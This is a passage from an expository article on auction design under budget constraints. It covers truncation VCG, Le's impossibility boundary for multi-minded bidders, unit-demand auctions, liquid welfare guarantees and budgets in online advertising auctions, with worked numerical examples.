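VCG on reduced values, which treats a bidder with a value of 10 and an average limit of 1 per click as if his value were 1, works for a single good without further limits. For the slots with 2 clicks and 1 click, its outcome may not be Pareto-optimal. Suppose bidder 1 has that value and limit, and bidder 2 has a value of 2 and an average limit of 2. Bidder 2 gets the better slot for 1, and bidder 1 gets the other for free. Bidder 1 could then buy half a click from bidder 2 for 1. He would have 1.5 clicks for a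 total of 1, which respects his average limit, and he would gain 4. Bidder 2 would be as well off as before.

Only the clinching auction's demand rule has to change. Each bidder now asks for the most he can add at the current price without exceeding his limit. Both bidders again clinch one click for free, which lets bidder 1 pay up to 2 for a second one. Bidder 2 quits at 2, and bidder 1 gets the better slot for 2, exactly 1 per click.

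Truthfulness follows as before, but Pareto optimality is harder to prove. With a hard budget, a bidder either has money to trade with or doesn't. With an average limit, he may be able to buy at one price and not at a slightly higher one, so the proof has to track the price at which each bidder's demand fell to zero. The limit is still public. Exceeding it is still infinitely bad, so the model doesn't describe a firm that can borrow at a cost.

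### Why a bidder can't use his one number to drain a rival

As with identical units, a bidder's report in these auctions determines only when he quits. He can make his rivals spend more by staying in longer, but he stays in for everything he wants at once, so he can't use the lie from the central proof.

Suppose bidder 3 in the first example, who values B and C at 3, tries to use up bidder 2's budget by reporting 9. At a price of 3.5, bidder 2 has spent 2.5 and can't afford another item at any higher price. Nobody else wants C, so bidder 3 has to buy it for 3.5 and loses 0.5. If he reports 3.2 instead, the other two pay 3.2 for their last items, and he still gets nothing.

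## Bidders who want one bundle or one item, and the exact limit of what is possible

The auctions in the previous section work only if the auctioneer knows every budget. If each bidder wants only a single item or one particular bundle, a deterministic auction can also work with private budgets, except when there are ties. Le also found that no auction meets the requirements once two bidders are interested in several bundles and one of them has a limited budget.

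### Truncation VCG

Le's auction, called truncation VCG, replaces each value with the smaller of the value and the bidder's budget. It then runs VCG on these truncated values as if there were no budgets. Suppose three bidders compete for one item:

| | Value | Budget | Truncated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Bidder 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Bidder 3 | 3 | 10 | 3 |

As in the earlier auction of a single unit to two bidders, the bidder with the highest truncated value wins and pays the second-highest truncated value, so bidder 2 gets the item for 4. VCG never charges a bidder more than his reported value, so truncation VCG never charges him more than his budget.

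Bidder 1 could win by claiming a budget above 5, but he would then owe 5, and he has only 4. Such a lie could benefit a bidder when there are several identical units, but with one item, his report affects only whether he wins.

The same rule works for several items if every bidder is single-minded, meaning that he wants one particular bundle and gets no value from anything that doesn't include all of it. Le gives an example of such bidders:

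| | Wants | Value | Budget | Truncated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | A | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Bidder 2 | B | 6 | Unlimited | 6 |
| Bidder 3 | A and B together | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Truncation VCG sells A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2, because their truncated values, 3 and 6, add up to more than bidder 3's 5. Bidder 1 pays nothing, since bidder 2 would get B even without him. Bidder 2 pays 2, because without him the items would go to bidder 3, whose truncated value is 2 higher than bidder 1's.

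*Modified VCG Mechanisms in Combinatorial Auctions with Budget Constraints* (Le, 2015) proves that the outcome is Pareto optimal by comparing it with any other allocation. The new winners can pay at most their truncated values. The seller and the bidders they replace together need at least those bidders' truncated values to be as well off as before. The auction already chose the highest total truncated value, so the new winners can't raise enough. Bidders who win either way won't contribute, because they get the same bundle. In the example, bidder 3 has a budget of 5 but would have to cover a total value of 13.

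The seller may earn little. In the example he collects 2, although bidder 3 would have paid 5 for the pair. If bidder 1 claims a budget of 5, bidder 2 pays nothing either. Bidder 1 doesn't gain from this lie, but the two could arrange it together. Le acknowledges that groups of bidders can manipulate truncation VCG, as they can VCG.

Le suggests using the auction for pollution rights, for communication links, or for car parts that buyers need for one specific model. The auction could also suit spectrum sales if the auctioneer knows that a company's existing equipment makes only one bundle useful to it.

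### Why no other auction qualifies

For single-minded bidders, any auction that meets the requirements must have the same outcomes as truncation VCG, apart from ties. Le proves this by starting with bidders whose budgets don't bind and adding binding budgets one at a time. The proof uses each bidder's threshold price, Le's term for the critical value for his bundle, which depends only on the others' reports.

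For one item, the argument runs as follows:

1. If no budget binds, Pareto optimality gives the item to the bidder with the highest value. The price each bidder faces is therefore the highest value among the others.
2. Suppose that only bidder 1's budget binds. The others' reports are of the kind covered by step 1, so his price is still the highest value among them. He wins if both his value and his budget are above that price. Otherwise the item goes to whichever of the others values it most. Either way, the bidder with the highest truncated value wins.
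3. Step 2 determines the price a bidder faces when one of the others has a binding budget. It is the highest truncated value among the others. The reasoning of step 2 then settles the case of two binding budgets, which settles the case of three, and so on.

In the first table, the budgets of bidders 1 and 2 bind. Bidder 2 faces a price of 4, which he can afford, and bidder 1 faces a price of 5, which he can't.

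The price of a bundle is the highest total truncated value the other bidders could reach with all the items, minus the highest they could reach without that bundle. In the second table, bidder 3's price for A and B together is 9.

### What "almost everywhere" leaves out

Le requires truthfulness and Pareto optimality only almost everywhere. They may fail for some combinations of values and budgets, as long as these combinations together have zero volume in the space of all combinations. If the values and budgets come from a continuous distribution, the probability that any of these combinations occurs is zero.

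Ties make this exception necessary. Suppose two bidders value an item at 9 and 5, and each has a budget of 2. Whichever bidder loses can claim a budget of 3 and win the item for 2, gaining 7 if he is the first bidder and 3 if he is the second. Pareto optimality can also fail at a tie. If two bidders with budgets of 2 value the item at 2 and 9, and the first buys it for 2, he gains nothing, while the second would gain 7 by buying it at the same price.

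Le considers two objections. The definition doesn't specify where the exceptions may lie, so a different choice might change the results. The definition might also allow so many profitable lies that the requirements become too easy to meet. The economists Agastya and Holden had shown that the set of equilibria can change markedly when truthfulness need only hold almost everywhere.

Le answers that truncation VCG needs the exception only where several allocations tie for the highest total truncated value. Allowing exceptions elsewhere adds no substantially different auctions, since every qualifying auction still matches truncation VCG almost everywhere. The looser standard also makes impossibility results stronger, because ruling out every auction that is truthful almost everywhere also rules out every auction that is truthful without exception.

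It remains unclear how often ties happen. Real budgets are often round numbers, so two bidders could easily have the same limit of $10 million. But a bidder needs to know about the tie to exploit it safely. If his rival's budget were 2.5 instead of 2, a bidder with a budget of 2 who claimed 3 would owe 2.5, more than he has.

### When truncation loses too much information

Truncation works for a single-minded bidder because the auction only needs to know how much he can and will pay for his one bundle. A bidder who may want several bundles, whom Le calls multi-minded, also has to say how much he prefers one to another. Truncation can erase this information:

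| | A | B | A and B | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1, true values | 0 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Bidder 1, truncated values | 0 | 3 | 3 | |
| Bidder 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Unlimited |

Adding A to B does not raise bidder 1's truncated value, although A is really worth another 6 to him. Truncation VCG gives him B and bidder 2 A, for a total value of 5, and neither pays anything. Bidder 1 gains 3 and bidder 2 gains 2.

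Both bidders would be better off if bidder 1 took everything and paid bidder 2 slightly more than 2. At a payment of 2.5, for example, bidder 1 gains 6.5 and bidder 2 gains 2.5. The seller gets nothing either way, so the outcome isn't Pareto optimal.

Truthfulness fails as well. Suppose bidder 1 claims that B alone is worth nothing to him. Giving him both items now yields the highest total truncated value, 3, and he pays the 2 that bidder 2 loses. He gains 7, instead of the 3 he would gain by reporting truthfully.

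Le's 2015 paper also proposes a different repair, budget VCG, which picks the allocation with the highest total value among those where every bidder can afford his VCG charge. In the example, bidder 1 gets both items for 2. Bidders have no reason to lie about their budgets, though they may lie about their values. Individual rationality can fail, although Le calls it obvious. In the running example with whole items, both items would cost bidder 1 7, more than his budget of 5, and would cost bidder 2 9, more than his budget of 8, so each bidder must get one. Bidder 2 then pays more than his value, either 4 for the item he values at 3 or 5 for the item he values at 4.

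### The boundary

Le sorts bidders by whether they may have a limited budget and whether they may be multi-minded. All budgets and values are private.

| Who is bidding | Auctions that meet the requirements almost everywhere |
|---|---|
| Nobody has a limited budget | Only VCG |
| Every bidder with a limited budget is single-minded | Only truncation VCG |
| One bidder with a limited budget is multi-minded, and everyone else is single-minded | A variant of truncation VCG |
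| One bidder with a limited budget is multi-minded, and so is at least one other bidder | None |

In the second row, bidders with unlimited money can be multi-minded. Truncation doesn't change their values, so each of them faces an ordinary VCG auction in which the others have truncated values.

**One multi-minded bidder.** The auction in the third row gives the multi-minded bidder a price list based on the others' truncated values and lets him pick the affordable bundle he likes best. It then allocates the remaining items to maximise the others' total truncated value and charges each of them his critical value.

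Suppose bidder 2 in the previous example wants only A, which he values at 2. Bidder 1 can then have B for free or both items for 2. He chooses both and gains 7, making the trade that truncation VCG missed. To keep A, bidder 2 would have to report more than 3, so that the pair would cost more than bidder 1's budget. Bidder 2 would then pay 3 for an item he values at 2.

**Two multi-minded bidders.** The auction can't always let both of them choose their favourite bundle. Le proves this with three bidders, only one of whom has a limited budget:

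| | A | B | A and B | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 15 | 10 | 25 | Unlimited |
| Bidder 2 | 30 | 11 | 41 | 12 |
| Bidder 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 | Unlimited |

The other bidders' budgets don't bind, so bidder 2 must face the VCG prices, which are 15 for A, 10 for B and 25 for both. He can afford only B. Pareto optimality then requires that A go to bidder 1, who values it more than bidder 3 does.

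To find the prices that bidder 1 faces, Le asks what would happen if he wanted a single item:

- If he wanted only A, bidder 2 would get B for nothing and could spend all 12 on A. Bidder 1 would win A only by reporting more than 12, so A costs him 12.
- If he wanted only B, bidder 2 could get A for 7, which is its value to bidder 3, and would have 5 left for B. Bidder 1 would win B by reporting more than 5, so B costs him 5.

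Bidder 1 therefore gains 3 from A, which the auction has to give him, but would gain 5 from B. He can get B by claiming that he wants only B and values it at 6. With bidder 1 no longer competing for A, bidder 2 buys it for 7 and can't afford B as well.

Two bidders are enough for a similar contradiction. Suppose bidder 1 has unlimited money and wants only A, which he values at 5.5. Bidder 2 values A at 6 and B at 7 and has a budget of 8. If bidder 1 is honest, bidder 2 gets B for nothing and A for 5.5. If bidder 1 claims to value each item at 5, bidder 2 faces a price of 5 for each and can afford only one. He takes B, and bidder 1 gets A for at most 5, a gain of at least 0.5. Fiat and colleagues' proof about hidden interest sets uses the same kind of lie.

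### Bidders who want at most one item

A bidder with unit demand would accept any of several items but wants only one, like an advertiser who can appear only once on a page. Aggarwal, Muthukrishnan and colleagues (2008), in *General Auction Mechanism for Search Advertising*, let each advertiser report a value and a maximum price for every slot. They compare an advertiser whose maximum price is below his value to someone buying a house that is worth more to him than the bank will lend him.

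Their auction finds a stable outcome, in which no bidder would want, and be able, to pay slightly more than the current price for a slot he doesn't have. Among the stable outcomes, it picks the one that every bidder likes best. A rising-price procedure shows how this works. Suppose there are three advertisers and two slots:

| | Value of better slot | Value of worse slot | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
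| Bidder 1 | 8 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Bidder 2 | 6 | 3 | Unlimited |
| Bidder 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

At first everyone wants the better slot. When its price reaches 1, bidder 3 can't go any higher and switches to the worse slot. When the better slot's price reaches 2.5, bidder 1 also switches. The price of the worse slot then rises to 1, where bidder 3 drops out. Bidder 2 gets the better slot for 2.5, and bidder 1 gets the worse one for 1.

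Bidder 1 values the better slot more than bidder 2 does, but bidder 2 would want a payment of 3 to swap slots, and bidder 1 has only 1.5 left. Claiming a larger budget wouldn't help bidder 1 either, because bidder 2 would compete for the better slot until it cost 4.

Aggarwal and colleagues prove that reporting honestly is a best choice for every bidder, and that no group of bidders can all gain by lying together. They prove a weaker form of Pareto optimality than the one used elsewhere in this field. It ignores the seller and requires only that no other outcome makes every bidder better off.

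Stability does give the stronger property, except when there are ties. In any alternative outcome that leaves no bidder worse off, a bidder who gets a slot pays at most its current price, since otherwise he would already have outbid the holder. Bidders who get nothing pay nothing, so the seller's revenue can't rise. If revenue stays the same, a bidder can gain only by taking a slot whose price equals his budget, and everyone he displaces must be indifferent to the change.

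#### Ties again

The truthfulness proof assumes that the auction is in general position, a condition that excludes certain coincidences among values and budgets. Equal budgets violate it, but so do less obvious cases. Batziou, Bichler and Fichtl (2022), in *Core-Stability in Assignment Markets with Financially Constrained Buyers*, give this example:

| | A | B | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
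| Bidder 2 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Bidder 3 | 5 | 3 | 10 |

When A costs 3 and B costs 1, bidders 1 and 2 have both reached their budget limits. Bidder 3 gains 2 from either item, because the difference between the two budgets equals the difference between bidder 3's two values. The auctioneer has to turn away either bidder 1, which gives a total value of 16, or bidder 2, which gives 13.

Aggarwal and colleagues suggest a consistent tie-breaking rule for such cases, which selects an outcome but doesn't restore truthfulness. Batziou and colleagues prove that no truthful auction always reaches a stable outcome when bidders have private budgets. Suppose three bidders value each of two items at 10 and have budgets of 1. Two of them each win an item at a price of 1, and the third gets nothing. If the third claims a budget of 2, any stable outcome must give him an item, and the price is still 1, so he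 gains 9.

Batziou and colleagues design an auction that can reach the stable outcome with the highest total value if the auctioneer turns away the right bidder whenever there is a tie. They prove that finding this outcome is NP-complete even when the auctioneer knows all the values and budgets, so a fast general method probably doesn't exist. If the auctioneer never has to make such a choice, he knows afterwards that the outcome was the best stable one.

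#### The only envy-free auction

Another way to handle ties is to require that no bidder would rather have another bidder's item at its price. Batziou and colleagues point out that this leaves a single item unsold when two bidders have the same budget and value the item equally, at more than that budget. Leaving the item unsold isn't Pareto optimal, so the auctioneer has to give up one of the two requirements at ties.

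Ashlagi, Braverman and Hassidim (2009) proved in *Ascending Unit Demand Auctions with Budget Limits* that a rising-price auction, which Demange, Gale and Sotomayor had designed for bidders without budgets, stays truthful when bidders have budgets. They also proved that every other truthful auction that is always envy-free has the same outcomes.

*Position Auctions with Budgets* (Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues, 2010) studies advertising slots that all bidders rank alike, with private values and private budgets. Its auction raises the prices of all the slots at the same time, with a separate price path for each. If everyone follows the intended strategy, the outcome is Pareto optimal and envy-free, and nobody gains by deviating, whatever the others' values and budgets are. When no two bidders have the same type, any other auction with these properties and no positive transfers gives the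 same outcome. This holds even if the seller knows the values and only the budgets are private.

### Why unit demand escapes the boundary

An advertiser who would accept either of two slots wants more than one bundle, so Le's definition counts him as multi-minded. Several such advertisers with limited budgets would fall in the last row of Le's table, where no auction exists, even though auctions for unit-demand bidders do exist.

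The theorems cover different families of values. In Le's table, a multi-minded bidder may report any values, as long as extra items never lower his value. An auction has to work for every such report, including one from a bidder who wants both A and B. Auctions for unit demand never have to handle that report.

Le's impossibility example depends on this difference. Bidder 1's price for B is 5 because bidder 2 wants B even after he has bought A. If the three bidders kept their values for A and B but wanted only one item each, bidder 2 would get A for 7, the most that bidder 3 would pay, and would have no use for B. Bidder 1 would then get B for nothing and gain 10, more than the 8 he would gain from buying A for 7. Both would get the item they like best at these prices, so the conflict would disappear.

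Le notes that the impossibility also holds for substitutes, meaning items that can replace each other, so it doesn't depend on items being worth more together. Unit demand is an extreme case of substitutes, but the proof uses additive values, which also belong to that family. Le's boundary is therefore exact only for the four types of bidder in the classification. An auctioneer who can rule out more values may still find a truthful, Pareto-optimal auction beyond that boundary.

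### When the auctioneer knows something about the values

Plain VCG can also work when the values are partly known. As described earlier, *The Incompatibility of Pareto Optimality and Dominant-Strategy Incentive Compatibility* proves that no auction for two bidders meets the requirements and also avoids arbitrary hoarding. But VCG meets every requirement if only one bidder has a limited budget, the auctioneer knows that budget, and everyone knows that at least one of the two bidders values all the items together at less than that budget.

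With two bidders, a VCG charge never exceeds either the payer's or his rival's value for all the items. If either value is below the payer's budget, the budget can't bind. The running example fails this condition, because both bidders value the pair at more than bidder 1's budget of 5. If bidder 2 valued the items at 2 and 2.5 instead, bidder 1 would get both for 4.5.

VCG is also the only auction that qualifies under this condition, given the rule against hoarding and a technical restriction on giving bundles away for free. Unlike Le's theorems, this result and the impossibility result use the narrower test of Pareto optimality that excludes payments to bidders.

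The opposite kind of public knowledge leads to dictatorial auctions. Suppose everyone knows that both bidders value each of two items at more than bidder 1's budget of 5, and that the auction always sells one item to each. One qualifying auction lets bidder 2 pick his favourite item for a fixed price of 4 and sells the other to bidder 1 for 5. Swapping items can't help both bidders, because bidder 1 has no money left to pay for the swap. But if payments to bidders were allowed, bidder 2 might buy bidder 1's item, so this auction would fail Le's test.

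### Bidders who can borrow

Ties cause trouble because budgets are hard limits. A bidder may still gain a lot from winning at a price equal to his budget, but he can't buy at any higher price. If he could borrow, his gain from winning would shrink gradually to zero as the price rose.

Suppose a bidder values an item at 10, has 5 in cash and can borrow at 20% interest. He is willing to pay up to 5 + 5/1.2, or about 9.17, and at that price he doesn't care whether he wins. The seller can give the item to the bidder willing to pay the most and charge him the most that any other bidder is willing to pay. Honesty is then a best choice even in a tie, because the loser would gain nothing by exaggerating.

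Such a bidder's utility isn't quasi-linear, because it is no longer his value minus his payment. Demange and Gale proved in 1985 that a truthful rule exists for unit-demand bidders with such utilities, provided that utility falls continuously as the payment rises. Aggarwal and colleagues needed a new proof because a hard limit breaks that continuity. Up to that limit, their bidders' utilities are linear in the payment, and *An Expressive Mechanism for Auctions on the Web* argues that this is too restrictive for many practical situations.

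*Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems* (2025) studies truthful rules for identical objects when each person can have at most one and there are more people than objects. It allows general preferences over the object and money, so it covers bidders whose willingness to pay depends on how much cash they have. As in the auctions for unit demand, the problem behind Le's boundary does not arise, because nobody who has bought one object needs money for another.

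## Auctions that accept a weaker standard of efficiency

Dobzinski and Paes Leme doubt that designers should insist on Pareto optimality. Most sellers also care about revenue, fairness or speed, so they need several auctions to choose from. But the uniqueness theorem leaves only the clinching auction for identical units with public budgets, and the impossibility theorems rule out every truthful, Pareto-optimal auction for different items with separate private values.

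Pareto optimality also doesn't rank imperfect outcomes. An outcome isn't Pareto optimal if two bidders could still gain by trading, whether they would gain a cent or a million dollars. Computer scientists who can't reach an optimum usually ask how close they can get, but answering that requires a number for each outcome, which Pareto optimality doesn't provide.

### Liquid welfare

The number that Dobzinski and Paes Leme propose is

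liquid welfare = the sum over bidders of the smaller of value received and budget.

This is the most that a seller who knew every value and budget could charge for the allocation. Without budgets, it equals the total value. In the running example, the budgets are 5 and 8:

| Bidder 1 receives | Bidder 2 receives | Total value | Liquid welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both items | Nothing | 9 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
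| Item 1, half of item 2 | Half of item 2 | 8.5 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| Item 1, a fifth of item 2 | Four fifths of item 2 | 8.2 | 5 + 3.2 = 8.2 |
| Nothing | Both items | 7 | 0 + 7 = 7 |

Bidder 1's value counts for at most 5. The best allocation gives him exactly that much value at the least loss to bidder 2, by giving him all of item 1 and a fifth of item 2. The second row shows the division that the central proof forces, which reaches 85% of the maximum. Giving everything to bidder 2 also reaches 85%, although bidder 1 would then want to buy from bidder 2.

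### Truthful auctions that guarantee a share of the maximum

No truthful auction always maximises liquid welfare. Suppose three bidders compete for one divisible good. Bidder 1 has a budget of 1, bidder 2 values the good at 2 and has a budget of 1, and bidder 3 values it at 1 and has a budget of 0.25. If bidder 1 values the good at 1.9, the best allocation gives him half. If he values it at 4, a quarter is worth his whole budget, so the best allocation gives him only a quarter and gives bidder 3 the last quarter. A truthful auction can't do this, because it can't give a bidder less of a single good when he reports a higher value.

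For one divisible good with public budgets, Dobzinski and Paes Leme prove that the clinching auction always achieves at least half of the maximum liquid welfare. They also design a uniform-price auction with the same guarantee. It finds the price at which the bidders with the highest values would buy the whole good by spending their full budgets. If their money runs out first, the next bidder gets the rest. Each bidder gets the share they would buy at that price but usually pays less for it, because truthfulness requires the payment to depend on the shares they would get by reporting lower values.

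In the earlier example, two bidders value the good at 3 and 2, and each has a budget of 1. At a price of 2, each can afford exactly half of it.

| | Bidder 1's share | Bidder 1 pays | Bidder 2's share | Bidder 2 pays | Liquid welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinching auction | 5/8 | 1 | 3/8 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Uniform-price auction | 1/2 | 0.69 | 1/2 | 0.69 | 2 |

The uniform-price auction never scores below the clinching auction.

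Its guarantee has a short proof. Let S be the total budget of the bidders who would spend everything, and let w be the highest value among the other bidders. No allocation can score more than S + w, because none of the others values the good at more than w. The auction scores at least S, because each bidder who spends everything gets a share worth at least his budget. It also scores at least w. This follows immediately if S is at least w. If S is below w, the price is w, and the next bidder's share brings the total to exactly w. The auction's score is therefore at least half of S + w, and so at least half of the best possible score.

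Neither auction can guarantee more than half of the best possible score. Suppose bidder 1 values the good at 1 and has unlimited money, while bidder 2 values it at 100 and has a budget of 1. Both auctions give everything to bidder 2 and score 1. Giving bidder 2 a hundredth of the good and bidder 1 the rest would score 1.99.

No truthful auction can guarantee more than three quarters of the optimal liquid welfare. Suppose two bidders have budgets of 1 and both value the good at 1,000. One of them, call him the first bidder, gets at most half. If his value were only 1, a truthful auction would still give him at most half, worth 0.5, and the second bidder counts for at most his budget of 1. The total is then at most 1.5, about three quarters of the 1.999 achieved by giving the second bidder a thousandth of the good and the first bidder the rest. For two bidders with equal public budgets, Dobzinski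 and Paes Leme construct an auction that guarantees three quarters. In 2013 they left open where the best guarantee lies between a half and three quarters in the general case.

They also give a deterministic, truthful auction for bidders with private budgets and decreasing marginal values, a setting where no truthful auction can guarantee Pareto optimality. The auction finds the bidder who is able and willing to pay the most for half of the good, and uses that amount to set prices for one half, with the price doubling from each slice to the next. The other bidders take turns buying what they like from this half. The top bidder may buy the other half for twice the runner-up's amount, or buy at prices based on the runner-up's amount. A bidder who becomes the top bidder by lying faces a price above what he is able or willing to pay. The guarantee is weak, since the worst-case ratio of the maximum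 score to the auction's score can grow with the logarithm of the number of bidders.

For different items, Dobzinski and Paes Leme left the general question open, but they claim that VCG on truncated values is truthful and maximises liquid welfare when each bidder gets exactly one item. It isn't truthful, for the same reason that truncation VCG fails for multi-minded bidders. Suppose bidder 1 values A at 10 and B at 3 and has a budget of 3, while bidder 2 values them at 2.5 and 2 and has plenty of money. Truncation lowers both of bidder 1's values to 3, and he gets B for nothing and gains 3. If he claims that B is worth only 1 to him, he gets A for 0.5 and gains 9.5.

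### What the cap leaves out

Liquid welfare caps each bidder's value at their budget, so it can fall when bidders make a trade that benefits them both. In the uniform-price example, bidder 1 has 0.31 left and values the good more than bidder 2 does. He could buy about an eighth of it from bidder 2 for 2.5 per unit, and both would gain, but liquid welfare would fall from 2 to 1.75.

In the more extreme example, with values of 1 and 100, the allocation with the highest liquid welfare gives 99% of the good to bidder 1, who values it a hundredth as much as bidder 2. If bidder 2 has paid his whole budget for the remaining 1%, no trade can improve on this. But liquid welfare ignores payments. If he has paid only 0.5, he can buy another half of the good from bidder 1 for the 0.5 he has left. The total value then rises from 1.99 to about 51.5, while liquid welfare falls to 1.49.

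Dobzinski and Paes Leme reply that efficiency should depend on the money bidders have during the auction, not on what they might gain from the goods later. They think this suits advertising, where bidders who bring more money keep the market healthy. They don't defend it everywhere, and say it would be "morally repugnant" to favour richer people in an auction of hospital beds.

### Simple auctions and bidders who learn

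Most large markets use simple formats in which truthful bidding isn't a best strategy, so an efficiency guarantee has to hold for whatever bids result. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* gives guarantees for bidders who learn from repeated play with no regret, which means that in the long run no fixed way of bidding would have done better on average. The pattern of bids then approaches a set of distributions called coarse correlated equilibria. The price of anarchy is the highest possible liquid welfare divided by the liquid welfare of the worst equilibrium.

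| Format | What a bidder pays | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| First-price, one auction per item | His own bid for each item he wins | 2.188 |
| All-pay, one auction per item | All his bids, even losing ones | 3 |
| Second-price, one auction per item | The highest rival bid for each item he wins | 2 |
| Generalised second-price, for advertising slots | The next-highest bid for each click | 2.582 |

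These bounds are tight, meaning some cases come arbitrarily close to them. A ratio of 2.188 guarantees about 46% of the maximum, and a ratio of 3 guarantees a third. Without budgets, the first-price ratio is 1.582.

The paper proves the first-price bound by considering a bidder who replaces his bids with a random fraction of his values. He would win much of what the best allocation gives him unless his rivals bid a lot for it. In a first-price auction, winners pay their bids, and no bidder's average payment exceeds his liquid welfare. If the new bids would cost more than his budget, he uses them only some of the time and otherwise stays out. Budgets raise the ratio because a bidder who has reached his limit counts twice in the calculation, once for his own share and once for the payments that keep others out.

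The step in which the bidder sometimes stays out works because budgets in this model limit only average payments. A bidder with a budget of 5 may pay 10 half the time and nothing the other half. This assumption fits an advertiser in thousands of small auctions better than a telecoms company in a single spectrum sale.

The results for the two second-price formats also need an assumption against overbidding. Suppose one bidder values an item at 1 and bids nothing, while another values it at 0.01 and bids 100. The second wins for free, and the first would have to pay 100 to beat him, so neither wants to change his bid. The ratio is 100, and it grows without limit as the second bidder's value approaches zero. The paper excludes such cases by requiring that the most a bidder could pay for what he wins, given his bids, is on average no more than his liquid welfare.

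A worst-case ratio may give only a weak guarantee for a particular auction. In the running example, the first-price bound guarantees a liquid welfare of 8.2/2.188, or about 3.75, but selling both items gives at least 5 no matter who gets them.

### One bidder out of place

*A near Pareto optimal auction with budget constraints* describes the Vickrey with Budgets auction, which sells one divisible good to bidders with private budgets and aims for approximate Pareto optimality. The auction deters bidders from understating their types but not from overstating them. Bidders with high reported values spend their whole budgets, one bidder at the cut-off spends part of his, and the rest get nothing. When no bidder would change his report after seeing the others', every other bidder spends his whole budget if his true value is above the cut-off bidder's reported value and gets nothing if it is below,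 so only the cut-off bidder can be out of order by true value.

The paper gives an example with two units for sale:

| | Value per unit | Budget | Reported value and budget | Units | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 19 | 18 | 19 and 18 | 1 | 18 |
| Bidder 2 | 9 | 1 | 9 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bidder 3 | 8 | 1.89 | 18 and 36 | 1 | 1.89 |
| Bidder 4 | 1 | 10 | 1 and 10 | 0 | 0 |

If everyone were honest, bidder 1 would buy both units for about 4.54. When bidder 3 exaggerates, bidder 1 pays 18 for a single unit and bidder 3 gets the other.

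The outcome isn't Pareto optimal, because bidder 2 values the good more than bidder 3 does and still has 1 to spend. But he could buy at most an eighth of a unit, for a gain of at most 0.125. The theorem doesn't limit this loss in general, since the misplaced bidder may hold a large part of the supply.

The lie also requires precise knowledge of the other bidders, because it leaves bidder 3 owing his entire budget. If bidder 4 valued a unit at 1.5 instead of 1, the same report would cost bidder 3 about 2.33, which he couldn't pay.

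### Stable outcomes for bidders who want bundles

*An Efficient and General Ascending Menu Auction under Budget Constraints* (Yang and Yu, 2024) presents an auction that does not guarantee truthfulness but handles different indivisible items, private hard budgets and any values for bundles, including complements. If bidders follow its rules honestly, the outcome is always Pareto optimal and in the core. An outcome is in the core if no bidder would rather have stayed away and no group that includes the seller could make a separate deal that leaves every member better off.

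Each bidder starts with a target gain equal to his highest value for any bundle. For each bundle, he offers his value minus the target, up to his budget, and makes no offer if the difference is negative. The auctioneer picks the assignment with the highest total offers. If a bidder gets nothing, he must lower his target, which raises his offers. The auction ends when everyone who still gets nothing has lowered his target to zero.

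The full article, in the Journal of Mechanism and Institution Design's *Special Issue in Honour of Vincent P. Crawford* (2024), includes an example with three items:

| | Wants | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | A, worth 6, or B, worth 2 | 2 |
| Bidder 2 | C, worth 5 | 2 |
| Bidder 3 | A, B and C together, worth 4 | 4 |

In the last round, the seller can get 4 from bidder 3 for everything, or 2 each from bidders 1 and 2. Bidder 1 by then offers 2 for either A or B, so three assignments tie. The tie-breaking rule favours earlier offers, and bidders bid on their favourite bundles first, so bidder 1 gets A and bidder 2 gets C, for a total value of 11. An earlier rising-price auction by Ausubel and Milgrom could give everything to bidder 3, for a total value of 4.

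Bidders can gain by lying. Suppose one bidder wants only item A, another wants only item B, and a third offers 5 for the pair. To win, the first two must together match the 5. If the first pretends that A is worth only 1 to him, he stops bidding at 1 and the second has to cover the remaining 4.

Yang and Yu leave open whether a truthful auction could also be efficient in this market. Because the market includes bidders with additive values, Fiat and colleagues' theorem already rules out a deterministic auction with both properties, at least if amounts of money can be arbitrarily small.

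An outcome in the core also may not have a high total value. Batziou and colleagues give an example in which two bidders value an item at 6 and 10 and each have a budget of 1. Selling to either for 1 is in the core. They also cite a 2021 result that finding the core outcome with the highest total value is intractable when bidders want bundles, even if the auctioneer knows every value and budget.

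*An ascending multi-item auction with financially constrained bidders* (van der Laan and Yang, 2016) instead relaxes the idea of market-clearing prices, for bidders who want only one item each. Its auction finds a constrained equilibrium when budgets rule out an ordinary one, but Batziou and colleagues note that this outcome may not be in the core.

Yang and Yu's *An Efficient and Strategy-Proof Multi-Item Ascending Auction under Financial Constraints* (2022) and *An Efficient and Incentive-Compatible Dynamic Multi-Item Auction Under Budget Constraints* (2025) present a truthful auction for such bidders that always reaches a core outcome, even when budgets are private. This result appears to contradict the theorem of Batziou and colleagues, in whose proof a bidder exaggerates his budget to break a tie.

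Models may differ in which amounts they allow, and this can affect whether a bidder gains by lying about his budget. In Yang and Yu's 2024 model, a single seller owns everything and all amounts are whole numbers. Suppose the seller has one item, and two bidders with budgets of 1 each value it at 10. If the loser claims a budget of 2, the seller can charge him 2, which he can't pay. If budgets could be any amount, a bidder who really had 2 could claim any budget above 1, such as 1.01, and pay no more than that. A truthful auction then couldn't charge him more than 1, so the loser could claim 2 and get the item at a price he can pay.

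### Budgets in advertising auctions today

Online advertising platforms don't rely on truthful auctions to handle budgets. According to *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets*, advertisers set a hard budget for each campaign, and this is the main setting for the software that bids for them. Topsort, which sells advertising technology, says that over 70% of advertisers on platforms such as Google depend on automated bidding.

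A model by Conitzer and colleagues represents such software by a single multiplier between 0 and 1, which scales down all of an advertiser's bids so that his money lasts. If the items in the running example are large batches of advertising space, and winners pay their own bids, the model gives this result:

| | Multiplier | Bids | Receives | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 0.8 | 3.2 and 4 | Item 1, 45% of item 2 | 5 |
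| Bidder 2 | 1 | 3 and 4 | 55% of item 2 | 2.2 |

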